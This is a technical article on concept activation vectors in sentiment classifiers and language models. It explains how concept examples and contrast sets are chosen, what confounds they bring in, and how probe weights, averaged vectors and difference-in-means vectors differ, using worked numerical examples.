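# Concept activation vectors in sentiment classifiers and language models

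## Sentiment classifiers, their activations and the origin of concept vectors in image recognition

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in the internal numbers of a neural network that stands for an idea a person has named, such as "stripes" or "positive adjectives". A researcher collects examples of the idea, runs them through the network and computes the direction from those internal numbers. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for image recognition and was presented at the ICML conference in 2018. Other researchers then applied the method to text, where an early test case was sentiment, meaning whether a piece of writing is favourable or unfavourable.

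### Sentiment classifiers and their data

A sentiment classifier takes a text and returns a score for each of a few classes, often just "positive" and "negative". The class with the highest score is the prediction. Stanford's *Deeply Moving*, a demonstration page for one such classifier, includes a one-line film review that illustrates why the task is difficult: "This movie was actually neither that funny, nor super witty." The review is negative, but a program that adds up good words and subtracts bad ones would find "funny" and "witty" and return "positive".

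Two collections of film reviews are standard for training and testing these classifiers. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, usually called IMDB after the website the reviews come from, has 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. According to the data set's notes, available as Hugging Face's *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, a review is negative if its rating is 4 or less out of 10 and positive if its rating is 7 or more. The compilers left out reviews with ratings in between, so classifiers trained on IMDB get no examples of lukewarm reviews. They also allowed at most 30 reviews per film and kept the films in the two halves separate, because otherwise a classifier could do well by memorising words peculiar to one film.

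The Stanford Sentiment Treebank is smaller and much more finely labelled. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, took 11,855 sentences from film reviews and used a parser to split them into 215,154 phrases. Three people rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive, and the team grouped the ratings into five classes. Because every phrase has a label, one can find where in a sentence a "not" turns praise into complaint. Most short phrases were rated neutral, and strong sentiment appeared mostly in longer ones. For several years, classifiers that ignored word order had stayed at about 80% accuracy on single sentences. The team's network, which combined words according to the sentence's grammar, reached 85.4%. A good part of sentiment therefore depends on how words combine, which matters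 for anyone who tries to capture it with a list of adjectives.

### Activations, directions, probes and gradients

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers it receives and passes the result to the next layer. The list of numbers a layer produces for a given input is called its activations. Real layers produce hundreds or thousands of numbers, but if a layer produced only two, such as (3, 2) for "a wonderful film" and (1, 1) for "a film about trains", each text could be plotted as a point on a graph.

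A direction in activation space is an arrow on that sheet. The arrow from the trains to the wonderful film is (2, 1), which means two steps right and one step up. If texts that contain praise generally lie further along this arrow than texts that don't, the arrow is a candidate for the concept "praise". *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) states the assumption behind this, which is that if a concept corresponds to a direction, moving the activations along that direction strengthens the concept.

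One way to find the arrow is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input instead of the text. In the toy case, the probe might double the first number, add the second, and classify a text as "praise" if the total is above 5. The text about the wonderful film scores 8 and the one about the trains scores 3. The probe's weights, (2, 1), give a direction at right angles to the line that separates the two groups. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes to study what individual layers contribute, and they still work on current models. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) trained probes on the activations of four language models to find environmental, social and governance themes in financial sentences. In all twelve comparisons, the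 probes gave better results than asking the models a yes-or-no question.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research on the internals of neural networks. They describe the many kinds of information that probing found between 2016 and 2019, and warn that researchers still need to consider what they can legitimately conclude from it. A probe can detect praise in a layer's activations even if no later layer uses that information.

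Testing whether the prediction depends on the concept requires a gradient, which is the list of rates at which an output changes as each activation changes. Suppose the score for "positive" is 0.5 times the first activation minus 0.2 times the second. The gradient is (0.5, −0.2). Raising the first activation by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the score, and raising the second by 0.1 subtracts 0.02. A full step along the praise arrow (2, 1) adds 1 and subtracts 0.2, so the score rises by 0.8, and praise pushes the prediction towards "positive" in this small network.

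### Stripes and zebras

Kim and colleagues started from the mismatch between the pixel values an image classifier works on and the concepts, such as stripes, wheels or lab coats, used by the people who have to trust it. The usual tool at the time was the saliency map, which marks each pixel of a picture according to how strongly it affects the class score. Kim and colleagues objected that a map covers only one picture, so someone who wants to know about zebras in general has to go through many maps and form an impression. They also objected that the user cannot choose which concepts the map picks up.

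They instead measured how sensitive the prediction "zebra" is to stripes across all the zebra pictures. The analyst runs photographs of striped things and random photographs through the trained network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear probe to tell the two sets apart. The CAV for "striped" is the vector perpendicular to the probe's decision boundary, pointing toward the striped side. For each zebra picture, the gradient shows whether a small move along the CAV would raise the zebra score. The TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) score is the share of zebra pictures where it would.

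The photographs can come from anywhere, and the network doesn't need to have had "striped" as a label. For one test the team took 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, which was enough to find that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. They wanted a method that people with little machine learning expertise could apply to any concept without retraining or altering the network, and that would give one number for a whole class. The method found some common-sense associations, such as red with fire engines, and some less welcome ones. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", even though the network had no class for gender.

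The best evidence that the scores mean something comes from an experiment where the team roughly knew the right answer. They made a data set of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and trained four networks on versions in which different shares of the captions were wrong. Then they tested the networks on pictures without captions. If accuracy held up, the network had been relying on the picture; if it fell, on the caption. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers followed this closely. Fifty people who got saliency maps for the same purpose picked out the more important of the two concepts 52% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. (Picture against caption is, admittedly, about as clean a pair of concepts as one could hope for.)

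They also tried the method on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a scale from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the mild form, the score was high for a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade, and the network did often misgrade grade 1 cases as grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight, which is the kind of feedback the method was meant to make possible.

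All of this depends on the CAV representing the concept it is named after. To check this, the team sorted pictures by the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) between each picture's activations and the CAV. In one test, they sorted pictures of stripes using a CAV built from pictures of CEOs. The three most similar pictures showed pinstripes, which they suggested may relate to the ties or suits that a CEO might wear.

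This result is reassuring, since a vector unrelated to CEOs would be unlikely to pick out pinstripes from all possible stripes. But pinstripes are not part of running a company. People in photographs of CEOs tend to wear them, so a vector built from those photographs may represent clothing as much as executives. A property that accompanies the concept in the examples in this way is a confound. Kim and colleagues recommended sorting as a way to expose biases in the pictures a user has chosen.

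### Human concepts and learned features

Kim and colleagues describe the method in terms of two spaces. The state of the network is a point in E_m, whose axes are things like pixel values and activations. People think in another space, E_h, whose axes are human concepts that nobody has fully listed. An interpretation is a function from E_m to E_h. They expected that any such function might fail to explain parts of E_m and would never cover every human concept. They use CAVs to translate between the two spaces.

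This translation produces a vector even from a random set of pictures, as Kim and colleagues point out. They added a significance test to catch such cases. So it helps to distinguish concepts from learned features. Here, a concept is an idea that a person names and defines by a set of examples. A learned feature is something the network represents and uses, whether or not anyone has a name for it.

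*Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) notes that definitions of "concept" vary, and quotes one that requires concepts, among other things, to be important for the model's decisions. Under that definition, it makes no sense to ask whether a concept matters to the network, because anything that didn't matter wouldn't be a concept. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022), a study of sentiment in a classifier of toxic comments, avoids this problem by separating the concept of sentiment, which a person defines through examples, from the feature of sentiment, which the classifier learns implicitly. The paper explicitly assumes that the two are closely aligned.

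Kim has since come to doubt that kind of alignment. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that some concepts belong only to people, some only to machines, and that even those that seem shared would differ on careful inspection. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, a single activation in a language model that tracked the labels of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank reasonably well. Hewitt and colleagues would rename it as a reminder that it probably differs systematically from human sentiment. However, they assume that human and machine concepts differ and don't measure how large the difference is for sentiment.

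### What changes with text

The 2017 paper dealt only with images and left other kinds of data to future work. By September 2021, Meta (2021) had added a general version of the method to Captum, its library for interpreting neural networks. The accompanying tutorial, *TCAV NLP*, applies it to a sentiment classifier trained on IMDB, using "positive adjectives" as the concept instead of stripes.

A photograph of a striped shirt contains the stripes, but Nejadgholi and colleagues remark that it is much less clear how to define a concept well in text. For images, *Capsule Lens* (2026) uses boxes that people have drawn around named objects and keeps the 100 pictures where the box fills the largest part of the frame. For text, it needs two separate procedures, one that gathers occurrences of related words in different contexts and another that takes whole texts people have labelled for meaning.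 The two can easily disagree. For example, "funny" belongs in any collection of positive words, even though the Stanford review that contains it belongs among the negative texts.

Researchers must also choose which activations to use. For a picture, Kim and colleagues could flatten all of a layer's activations into one list. Most current text models are transformers, which divide a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a separate list of activations for each token at every layer. Models of the BERT type add a special token, [CLS], whose activations serve as a summary of the whole text. The final classifier works from this summary, so the token has to carry all the necessary information from the input (*MaxPoolBERT*, 2025). These models are small by today's standards but still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists them among the current options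 for fast decisions in software.

A CAV for a BERT-type classifier can therefore use the [CLS] activations. Models without a [CLS] token require using the last token's activations or combining those of all tokens. Hazenoot and colleagues compare the last token with the average and the maximum over all tokens. Concept vectors don't transfer freely between [CLS] and ordinary tokens. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) uses separately trained concept vectors for [CLS], on the grounds that summaries and ordinary tokens occupy different spaces.

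A researcher can use a concept vector to measure how much a prediction depends on the concept, or to steer the model by adding the vector to its activations while it runs. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) uses a positive-minus-negative vector to steer a language model towards more favourable output.

In both uses, the network may not have learned the concept a person has chosen. Kim wrote on a slide for a 2018 talk, reported in Domino's *Model interpretability with TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors)*, that the score gives a concept's importance "if and only if your network has learned about it". *FastCAV* (2025), a later method for computing the vectors quickly, treats a concept as not sufficiently learned if a probe cannot separate its examples from random ones. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a probe could separate pictures of CEOs from random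 pictures by their suits, and a probe for positive adjectives could succeed on some property of the example sentences unrelated to being positive.

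## How a concept is written down as example sentences

### Adjectives among full stops

The positive adjectives in Captum's tutorial show how such a property enters the examples. The tutorial's classifier takes exactly seven tokens, so every concept example is seven tokens long. The words are partly hand-picked, and full stops fill the other places, sometimes with the filler word "pad" at the end. The words appear in different positions so that the concept does not depend on position. A typical example is two full stops, "so good", and three more full stops. The contrast examples, called "neutral", are random lines from a data set of Gutenberg poems, such as "it flows so long as falls the".

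The tutorial prints ten examples from each set. Every printed positive example has four to six full stops and none of the lines of verse has any, so full stops alone are enough to sort all twenty correctly. A linear probe uses whatever separates the two sets, so the vector for "positive adjectives" may partly represent "mostly punctuation". The tutorial doesn't test whether the probe relied on the full stops. Contrast examples with words like "wooden" or "annual" among the same full stops would have removed this difference.

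The words in the printed sample are a little strange too. "Love it" and "like it" aren't adjectives, and the actual adjectives include "grotesque" and "antic". Both are old synonyms of "fantastic" in the sense of "bizarre", so they may have come from a thesaurus. The supposedly neutral verse includes "peaceful" and "worthless". Captum warns that the sets are for demonstration and that users must decide for themselves what belongs in a concept, so it would be unfair to judge the whole method by these sets.

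### Searching for a keyword

Real sentences avoid the problem with the full stops, and the easiest way to get them is to search an existing collection. *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a tutorial for LIT, a Google tool for inspecting models, does this with a BERT-type classifier and sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. To find out whether mentions of acting affect the predicted sentiment, the user searches for "acting|actor|actress", where the bar means "or", and saves the 28 matching reviews as a "slice". By default, the tool compares the slice with random reviews from outside it.

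Keywords identify a topic only roughly. A search for "acting" misses a review that praises "the cast" and, unless it is limited to whole words, matches "distracting", which is a complaint. The matching reviews also contain whatever else the reviewers wrote, including whether they liked the film.

LIT's warning is about this last problem. Suppose a user creates a slice by searching for "music", and every review in it is very positive. The test would show that "music" pushes the prediction towards positive, but the effect might come entirely from the reviews' sentiment. This example is hypothetical, but the same doubt applies to the tutorial's 28 acting reviews, because the tutorial doesn't break them down by sentiment.

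One of the tutorial's remedies is to use more examples, with at least 15 as a rule of thumb. This helps if the glowing reviews turned up by chance in a small sample. But if people who write about film music mostly do so because they enjoyed it, a larger sample will have the same bias. In that case, it is better to choose contrast examples that share the unwanted property. If all the pictures of stripes show T-shirts, the user can contrast them with pictures of T-shirts without stripes. For film music, the contrast examples would be glowing reviews that don't mention the music.

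### A lexicon and a sentence template

Nejadgholi and colleagues instead generated their examples, so that they could control what each sentence contained. To define a concept of sentiment for their study of a toxic-comment classifier, they started with the NRC-VAD lexicon, which has human ratings for 20,000 English words. They took the ratings for valence, or how pleasant a word's meaning is, rescaled them to run from −1 to 1, and divided that range into five levels. Neutral covers −0.25 to 0.25, and the "very negative" and "very positive" levels begin at −0.75 and 0.75.

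For each level, they selected 100 adjectives by hand, taking the most frequent ones that can describe people from the words that occur mainly as adjectives in the British National Corpus. Each adjective fills the blank in "They are ___." This gives five sets of 100 sentences that differ only in the adjective, such as "They are terrible" and "They are wonderful".

This template avoids most of the problems above. The sentences have the same grammar and subject, are nearly the same length, and don't mention a film, a shop or an ethnic group. The five levels also serve as checks on each other. If the classifier were reacting to the words "They are" rather than the adjective, the neutral set would have had the same effect as the negative ones, and it didn't. The team also made two control sets, one with swear words in the same template, which the classifier should react to, and one of random tweets,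 which have no common idea.

All other ways of expressing sentiment remain untested. People also write "I loved it", "not terrible" and "I want my money back", and a vector from "They are ___" might have little to do with how the network handles these. Nejadgholi and colleagues name the single grammatical construction as a limitation. It would be a serious limitation for film reviews, because the Stanford treebank showed how much their sentiment depends on the way words combine.

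Valence also differs from opinion, because a word can be unpleasant without criticizing anyone. One of the paper's examples, "Muslims are grieving", has negative sentiment but isn't abusive. A low-valence set can therefore mix insults with misfortunes, and the template doesn't separate them.

The choice of subject matters, even when the subject is as neutral as "They". In a second experiment, the team replaced "They" with groups such as women, immigrants and disabled people, and used "These things" as a baseline. They treated the result as a different concept, the association of a sentiment with a group, and the classifier's responses changed a great deal for several groups.

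### Texts that people have labelled

Some concepts cannot be captured by a word list. Implicit abuse, for instance, contains no slurs or swearing, so neither a keyword search nor a lexicon will find it. In the earlier paper *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) used texts that people had labelled to represent explicit and implicit abuse. They wanted to know why classifiers that recognised explicit abuse missed subtler kinds, such as anti-Asian hate speech about COVID.

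Labelled texts are more varied than sentences built from a template, but texts with the same label may also share features unrelated to the concept. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) builds the concepts "hate" and "no hate" from tweets about the 2020 US election, with hashtags and usernames left in. If supporters of one candidate wrote more of the hateful tweets in the sample, a campaign hashtag would help predict the label. The same study also contrasts Shakespeare with computer science. Its printed examples are famous lines like "Brevity is the soul of wit" for Shakespeare and textbook definitions for computer science, so a probe could separate them by century or genre instead of by subject.

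Researchers can check for clues specific to one source by testing on sentences from another. In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) used 1,400 labelled review sentences, 200 from Amazon and 600 each from IMDb and Yelp, with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences from each site. They fitted their representation of sentiment on two sites and tested it on the third. "Battery life is also great!" and "The manager was the worst" have little in common apart from being opinions, so a direction that depended on the vocabulary of film reviews would do badly on the other sites. But this test would not detect a clue found on all three sites, such as exclamation marks after praise.

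### Retrieval through a knowledge graph

Labelling is slow, and ready-made collections cover only a few concepts. In *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024) get the examples from Wikipedia instead. For retrieval they use Wikidata, a knowledge graph whose entries are linked to Wikipedia articles. A knowledge graph is a network of entries joined by named links, such as "subclass of".

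The user types a word, such as "house", and selects the intended meaning, which could be a building, a television drama, a kind of dance music or a chamber of the US Congress. The program then shows examples. If they are too narrow or too broad, the user can move up the concept graph to "building" or down to "cottage", and can add sub-concepts to the search. For a text concept, the program splits the article on the concept into sentences and drops those under 50 or over 500 characters. If too few are left, it takes sentences from articles on subclasses. The contrast examples are random sentences from more than 25,000 other articles.

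The main experiments used up to 200 sentences on each side. The number of available sentences ranged from 609,456 for "sport" and its sub-concepts to 313 for "apple" and 55 for "tow truck". The team also tried 30, 50, 200 and 1,000 examples per concept. With 30 or 50, probe accuracy was fairly low and, for some concepts, fluctuated from layer to layer. It was more stable with larger sets and highest with 1,000. The published curves are for an image model, but the team observed similar trends in their text models. LIT's minimum of 15 therefore seems low for naturally occurring sentences, though a template may need fewer examples because there is less irrelevant variation to average out.

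Both sets of sentences come from Wikipedia, so encyclopedic style doesn't distinguish them. A more basic problem is that a sentence from an article about apples may not be about apples. It could be about an orchard owner or a trade agreement, and the length filter wouldn't remove it.

For sentiment, the approach has a further problem. Wikipedia can supply sentences about happiness or criticism, but an article about praise doesn't praise anything. The vector would stand for sentiment as a subject of discussion, which is not what a review classifier has to recognise. (Tětková and colleagues tested sport, fruit and motor vehicles, where this doesn't arise.)

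### Examples written by language models

Tětková and colleagues considered asking a language model for concepts but decided against it because they judged the answers unreliable and hard to reproduce. Many researchers have since been more willing to use language models. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) prompted a language model with a few sample items to write more like them, giving 20 sentences for each concept and 20 for a contrasting one. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) also used a language model to choose the concepts. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, proposed pairs of opposites and then wrote ten sentences for each concept in a pair.

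This is quick and works for any idea one can describe, but it gives little control over what else changes between the two sets. According to *AutoLexSteer* (2026), length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing often differ along with the concept, so the vector may encode these instead.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, put the most work into preventing this. They collected 30,000 short passages from Project Gutenberg books to use as patterns. For each passage, one instance of GPT-4o wrote a new text with the same structure that contained the concept, and another instance wrote one that did not. In one passage, Miss Anstice says that she wants the girls to understand something. In the version with the concept "ambition", a confident Jake announces, "I aim to reach a million followers this year." In the version without it, Sarah posts,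 "I need the followers to see this."

A generated text doesn't always match its intended label, so the team had the model label every text again according to a written definition of the concept. They revised the labelling instructions until the labels were over 90% accurate on at least 360 texts that people had labelled. Then they kept only the pairs whose two texts got opposite labels. The number of examples left per concept ranged from 8,296 for "investigation" to 15,350 for "envy".

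Pairing removes differences in sentence structure, which would otherwise be the easiest signal for a probe to use, but the sentences can still differ in other ways. A difference in names, such as Jake and Sarah, is harmless in one pair. But if the model wrote ambitious lines for men more often than for women, the vector for ambition would partly encode the gender of the names. Checking the labels wouldn't reveal this, because the labels would be correct.

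Another common precaution, especially in work on emotions, is to ban obvious words. The prompt in one Anthropic study forbade the writer to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), which follows that study, used 205,200 short stories written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. Every emotion appears with every topic, so a vector for grief can't simply be a vector for a topic such as hospitals or funerals.

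Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much such a ban achieves, using stories that another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had written from the same prompt. Barenholtz discarded 493 of the 1,300 generated texts, nearly all because they named an emotion, and represented each remaining story as an average of fixed word vectors. These vectors record which words a word usually appears near, and they ignore word order. This method assigned 41 to 51% of new stories to the correct emotion out of twelve, compared with about 8% for uniform guessing. A story about a desperate man who has lost his job and his wife can omit the word "desperate" and still contain many words associated with it.

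It is less clear whether that vocabulary should count as a confound. People use words about loss when they write about despair, and readers use those words to recognize it. But a vector that responds to any mention of unemployment or divorce is not yet a vector for despair, and these stories aren't enough to tell the two apart.

The choice of writer can also matter, although it made little difference for valence in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories for each of 171 emotions, plus 40 neutral ones, then ran both sets through both models. In all four combinations, the main axis along which the emotion vectors varied had a peak correlation with human valence ratings between 0.72 and 0.83.

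For arousal (how agitated or calm an emotion is), however, the correlation with the second axis reached 0.45 and 0.41 in the two models with Gemma's stories, but only 0.17 and 0.21 with Apertus's. Since both models did better with Gemma's stories, the difference seems to come from the texts, not from a match between a model and its own writing. These results are encouraging for sentiment, which is close to valence, but they are a reason to be careful with finer distinctions. They also cover only fiction written by language models. The Claude-based replication includes the same caveat about its own vectors, which reflect emotion "as Claude renders it in fiction".

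### What the concept is set against

The contrast examples have so far appeared mostly as a source of accidental differences. They also help decide what the concept means. In one common way of computing the vector, the difference in means, one averages the activations of each set and subtracts:

vector = average of concept examples − average of contrast examples

Half of the formula does not use the concept examples. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out that the vector can therefore depend strongly on a choice that is "rather arbitrary" and that earlier work had largely overlooked.

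Suppose a layer has only two activations, the first measuring how favourable a text is and the second how opinionated it is. Favourable reviews average (4, 3), unfavourable ones (0, 3) and plain descriptions of films (2, 1). Subtracting the unfavourable average from the favourable one gives the vector (4, 0), which measures only favourability. Subtracting the descriptive average instead gives (2, 2), which weights favourability and opinion equally. A text's score along this second vector is twice the sum of its activations, so the average favourable review scores 14, while the average unfavourable review and the average description both score 6. An especially scathing review at (0, 5) would score 10 and so count as more "positive" than the average description, even though the concept examples were all favourable and every example was labelled correctly.

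Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues wrote a set of sentences that makes this comparison with real models. Each of 24 topics has one positive sentence and three possible contrasts. For films, the positive sentence is "I found the film wonderfully engaging", and the contrasts are:

- negative: "I found the film painfully dull."
- descriptive: "I watched the film in the evening."
- indifferent: "I had no strong feelings about the film."

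They computed the difference-in-means vector on some of the topics and measured how much of the corresponding difference it captured on the topics they had left out. In Llama-3.1-8B, it captured 24% when the contrast sentences were negative, 53% when they were descriptive and 88% when they were indifferent. The indifferent contrast carried over best in four of the five models. The exception was OLMo-3-7B, where all three figures were below 20%.

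Indifference may appear to make the best contrast only because people have few ways to say they don't care. If most of the indifferent sentences resemble "I had no strong feelings about", much of the difference is a fixed piece of wording, which carries over to new topics very well. The positive and negative film sentences share their grammar, so fixed wording contributes less to the difference between them. Worse examples can therefore produce a more consistent vector. The collection is also small, with one sentence per topic and type, and the uncertainty around most of these figures is wide.

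The choice of contrast sentences also affected a claim about pain. Tagliabue and colleagues, whose work Barenholtz re-examined, had found a "pain" direction in language models with a cosine similarity of only 0.21 to negative emotion, which made the two look nearly separate. But the contrast set for pain included sentences about fear and negative emotion, so the subtraction removed much of what they share with pain and left what distinguishes pain from other bad feelings. Against a common neutral baseline, the similarity was 0.77. Both figures are correct, but the second is for what distinguishes pain from ordinary life.

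Random contrast examples keep the analyst from picking a convenient opposite, but the analyst still has to choose a source, and random poetry is a different contrast from random tweets. The vector also varies somewhat between random draws from the same source. Tětková and colleagues redrew their random Wikipedia sentences ten times and compared the resulting vectors. Depending on the concept, the average cosine similarity was between 0.72 and 0.86 for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and between 0.59 and 0.76 for BERT itself. They describe this as high robustness. The vectors are far more alike than unrelated ones would be, but a similarity of 0.59 corresponds to an angle of about 54 degrees, which is large for vectors that are supposed to represent the same direction.

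An analyst can get the most specific contrast by editing the concept examples themselves. LIT's tutorial does this for gender by taking every review that contains "actor", replacing the word with "actress", and comparing the two sets. The rest of each review is the same in both sets, so it cancels out. However, the concept becomes much narrower, since the vector now represents the difference between two words.

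| Method | Examples | Contrast | What else the examples may carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in padding (Captum) | Seven tokens each; ten printed per set | Random lines of poetry | Full stops; badly chosen words |
| Keyword search (LIT) | 28 reviews for "acting"; at least 15 advised | Random reviews, or a chosen slice | The reviewers' opinions and other topics |
| Lexicon and template (Nejadgholi and colleagues) | 100 adjectives for each of five levels | Other levels and control sets for comparison | One sentence form; misfortune mixed with criticism |
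| Labelled reviews (Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues) | 1,400 from three sites, half of them negative | Reviews with the opposite label | Topic, style and punctuation |
| Knowledge graph and Wikipedia (Tětková and colleagues) | Usually 200 sentences | The same number of random sentences | Sentences that are off the subject |
| Model-written opposites (*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*) | 10 sentences | 10 sentences for the opposite | Differences in length and wording; the model's idea of the concept |
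| Model-written pairs (Abdelwahab and colleagues) | 8,296 to 15,350, both sides together | The same sentence pattern without the concept | Habits of the model, such as who gets which role |
| Model-written stories (van der Ben and colleagues) | 9 for each of 171 emotions | 40 neutral stories | Typical situations and vocabulary; the writer's style |

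## How the examples become a direction in a text model

Once the model has processed the example sentences, the remaining step is to turn their activations into a vector. Several methods do this, and they can give quite different directions for the same sentences.

### The weights of a probe

Kim and colleagues used a linear probe, which gives each text a score:

score = w · a + b

Here a is the text's list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a fixed number. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The score is zero everywhere on the probe's boundary, so w is perpendicular, or normal, to it and serves as the CAV:

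CAV = w

The probe can be trained in different ways. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and finds the weights that make the correct labels most probable. A linear support vector machine gives each text a penalty of max(0, 1 − t × score), where t is +1 for concept examples and −1 for contrast examples, so a text far enough on the correct side gets no penalty. Both methods usually also penalise large weights, which is called regularisation.

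These rules reward weights for sorting the texts, whether or not they point along the concept. In a text model, many different weights can sort equally well. The base version of RoBERTa has 768 activations per token, and a probe with fewer texts than activations can nearly always sort them perfectly, even if the labels are random. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, illustrated the problem with data in two and three dimensions, where one could rotate a trained probe quite far before its classification loss rose much. (Walker's tests on real networks used images.)

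### Averaging the concept examples

Nejadgholi and colleagues met a severe form of this problem in their study of implicit abuse. They trained probes on RoBERTa activations and found that the choice of random texts changed the results so much that they could not reproduce them. They mention this in a footnote that gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. They then gave up the probe, and the random texts with it, and averaged the concept examples:

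averaged CAV = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Each r is the list of [CLS] activations for one randomly chosen concept example. Repeating the draw gives many CAVs for the same concept. For implicit abuse, the team had 100 examples per concept and made 1,000 CAVs, each the average of 5 examples. In the later sentiment study, Nejadgholi and colleagues made 100 CAVs per concept, each the average of 50. An average of 5 texts varies much more than an average of 50, so the spread of results in one study isn't comparable with the spread in the other.

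Averaging has a cost. An averaged CAV is an arrow from the point where all activations are zero to the middle of the concept examples, so it includes whatever those examples share with every other text. Suppose the concept examples average (5, 1) and random texts average (5, 0). The first activation is high for all texts, and only the second has anything to do with the concept. If the gradient of the class score is (−0.3, 1), the two kinds of vector give:

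- averaged CAV: (5, 1) · (−0.3, 1) = −1.5 + 1 = −0.5
- difference-in-means vector: (0, 1) · (−0.3, 1) = 0 + 1 = +1

The two vectors give opposite signs for the concept's effect on the class score. The difference vector gives the correct sign for what sets the concept apart from other texts, because the −1.5 comes entirely from the part that random texts also have.

This could explain why, in both studies, the control concept made from random tweets had an average TCAV score of 0 for every classifier and every label. A TCAV score is the share of inputs with positive sensitivity, so a direction unrelated to the class should average about 0.5 over many draws. A score of 0 means that moving along the concept direction lowered the class score for almost every input.

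In the example, the averaged CAV for random texts is (5, 0), which gives a sensitivity of −1.5. If the gradient is similar for all inputs, every sensitivity is negative and the score is 0. This is plausible for an abuse classifier, since the average random tweet is harmless and adding more of it to a text should make the text look more harmless. The implicit-abuse study also found that the choice of input texts had little effect on the scores, which fits a gradient that hardly varies between inputs.

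This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, and neither study tests it. Nejadgholi and colleagues treat the zeros as the expected result for a set of examples with no common idea. One could test the explanation by subtracting the average random tweet from every CAV and seeing whether the control moves towards 0.5.

If the inference is right, a concept with a score of 0 may still influence the model. The concept in the example raises the class score but would still get 0, because its effect doesn't outweigh the shared part. High scores would be more trustworthy, since those concepts did outweigh it. The shared part might also explain some of the stability that was a reason for averaging, since the vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.92 even though they represent opposite concepts here.

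### Subtracting the contrast examples

The difference-in-means vector, the concept average minus the contrast average, removes the shared part. It also appears in the literature under other names.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, arrived at it by reversing the probe's task. A probe predicts the label from the activations, whereas their pattern-based CAV comes from predicting each activation from the label:

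pattern-based CAV = cov(a, t) / var(t)

The numerator is the covariance of each activation with the label t, and the denominator is the variance of t. If t is 1 for concept examples and 0 for contrast examples, and a share p of the examples show the concept, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in means, and the variance is p(1 − p). The ratio is therefore the difference in means. The general formula could also take graded labels, such as star ratings, but Pahde and colleagues leave concepts with more than two labels to future research.

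FastCAV subtracts the average of all the examples, concept and contrast together, from the concept average. Schnoor and colleagues show that this gives the difference-in-means vector multiplied by the share of contrast examples, so the two vectors always point in the same direction. They also show a connection to ridge regression, a probe that fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. With equal numbers of concept and contrast examples, a strong enough penalty turns the probe's weights towards the difference in means. How far the probe's direction is from the difference in means therefore depends partly on the penalty strength the analyst chooses. Their experiments used synthetic data, images and time series, but the algebra also holds for a text model's activations.

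### How noise turns a probe away from the concept

Pahde and colleagues also worked out why a weakly regularised probe can point in a different direction. Suppose praise raises the first activation by 1 and has no effect on the second, while text length, which is unrelated to praise here, raises or lowers both together. Over many texts the effect of length averages out, so the difference-in-means vector is close to (1, 0), the true direction of praise.

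A probe can sort the texts better by subtracting part of the second activation from the first, because this cancels much of the variation due to length. If the first weight is 1 and the shared noise has a variance of 1, the weight that leaves the least noise is:

second weight = −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

τ is the angle of the shared noise, which is 45 degrees if both activations move equally, and σ² is the variance of the remaining noise in each activation. With τ = 45 degrees and σ² = 0.1, the second weight is −0.5/0.6, or about −0.83. The probe's vector is (1, −0.83), about 40 degrees from the praise direction.

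These weights detect praise well, but a step along them lowers the second activation, which praise doesn't affect. If a class score depends only on that activation, its gradient is (0, 1) and its true sensitivity to praise is zero. The probe's vector gives a sensitivity of −0.83, so praise would appear to lower the class score. In a similar toy experiment by Pahde and colleagues, the model's output didn't depend on the concept, but the sensitivity measured with a probe changed with the angle of the noise, while the sensitivity measured with the pattern-based CAV stayed at zero.

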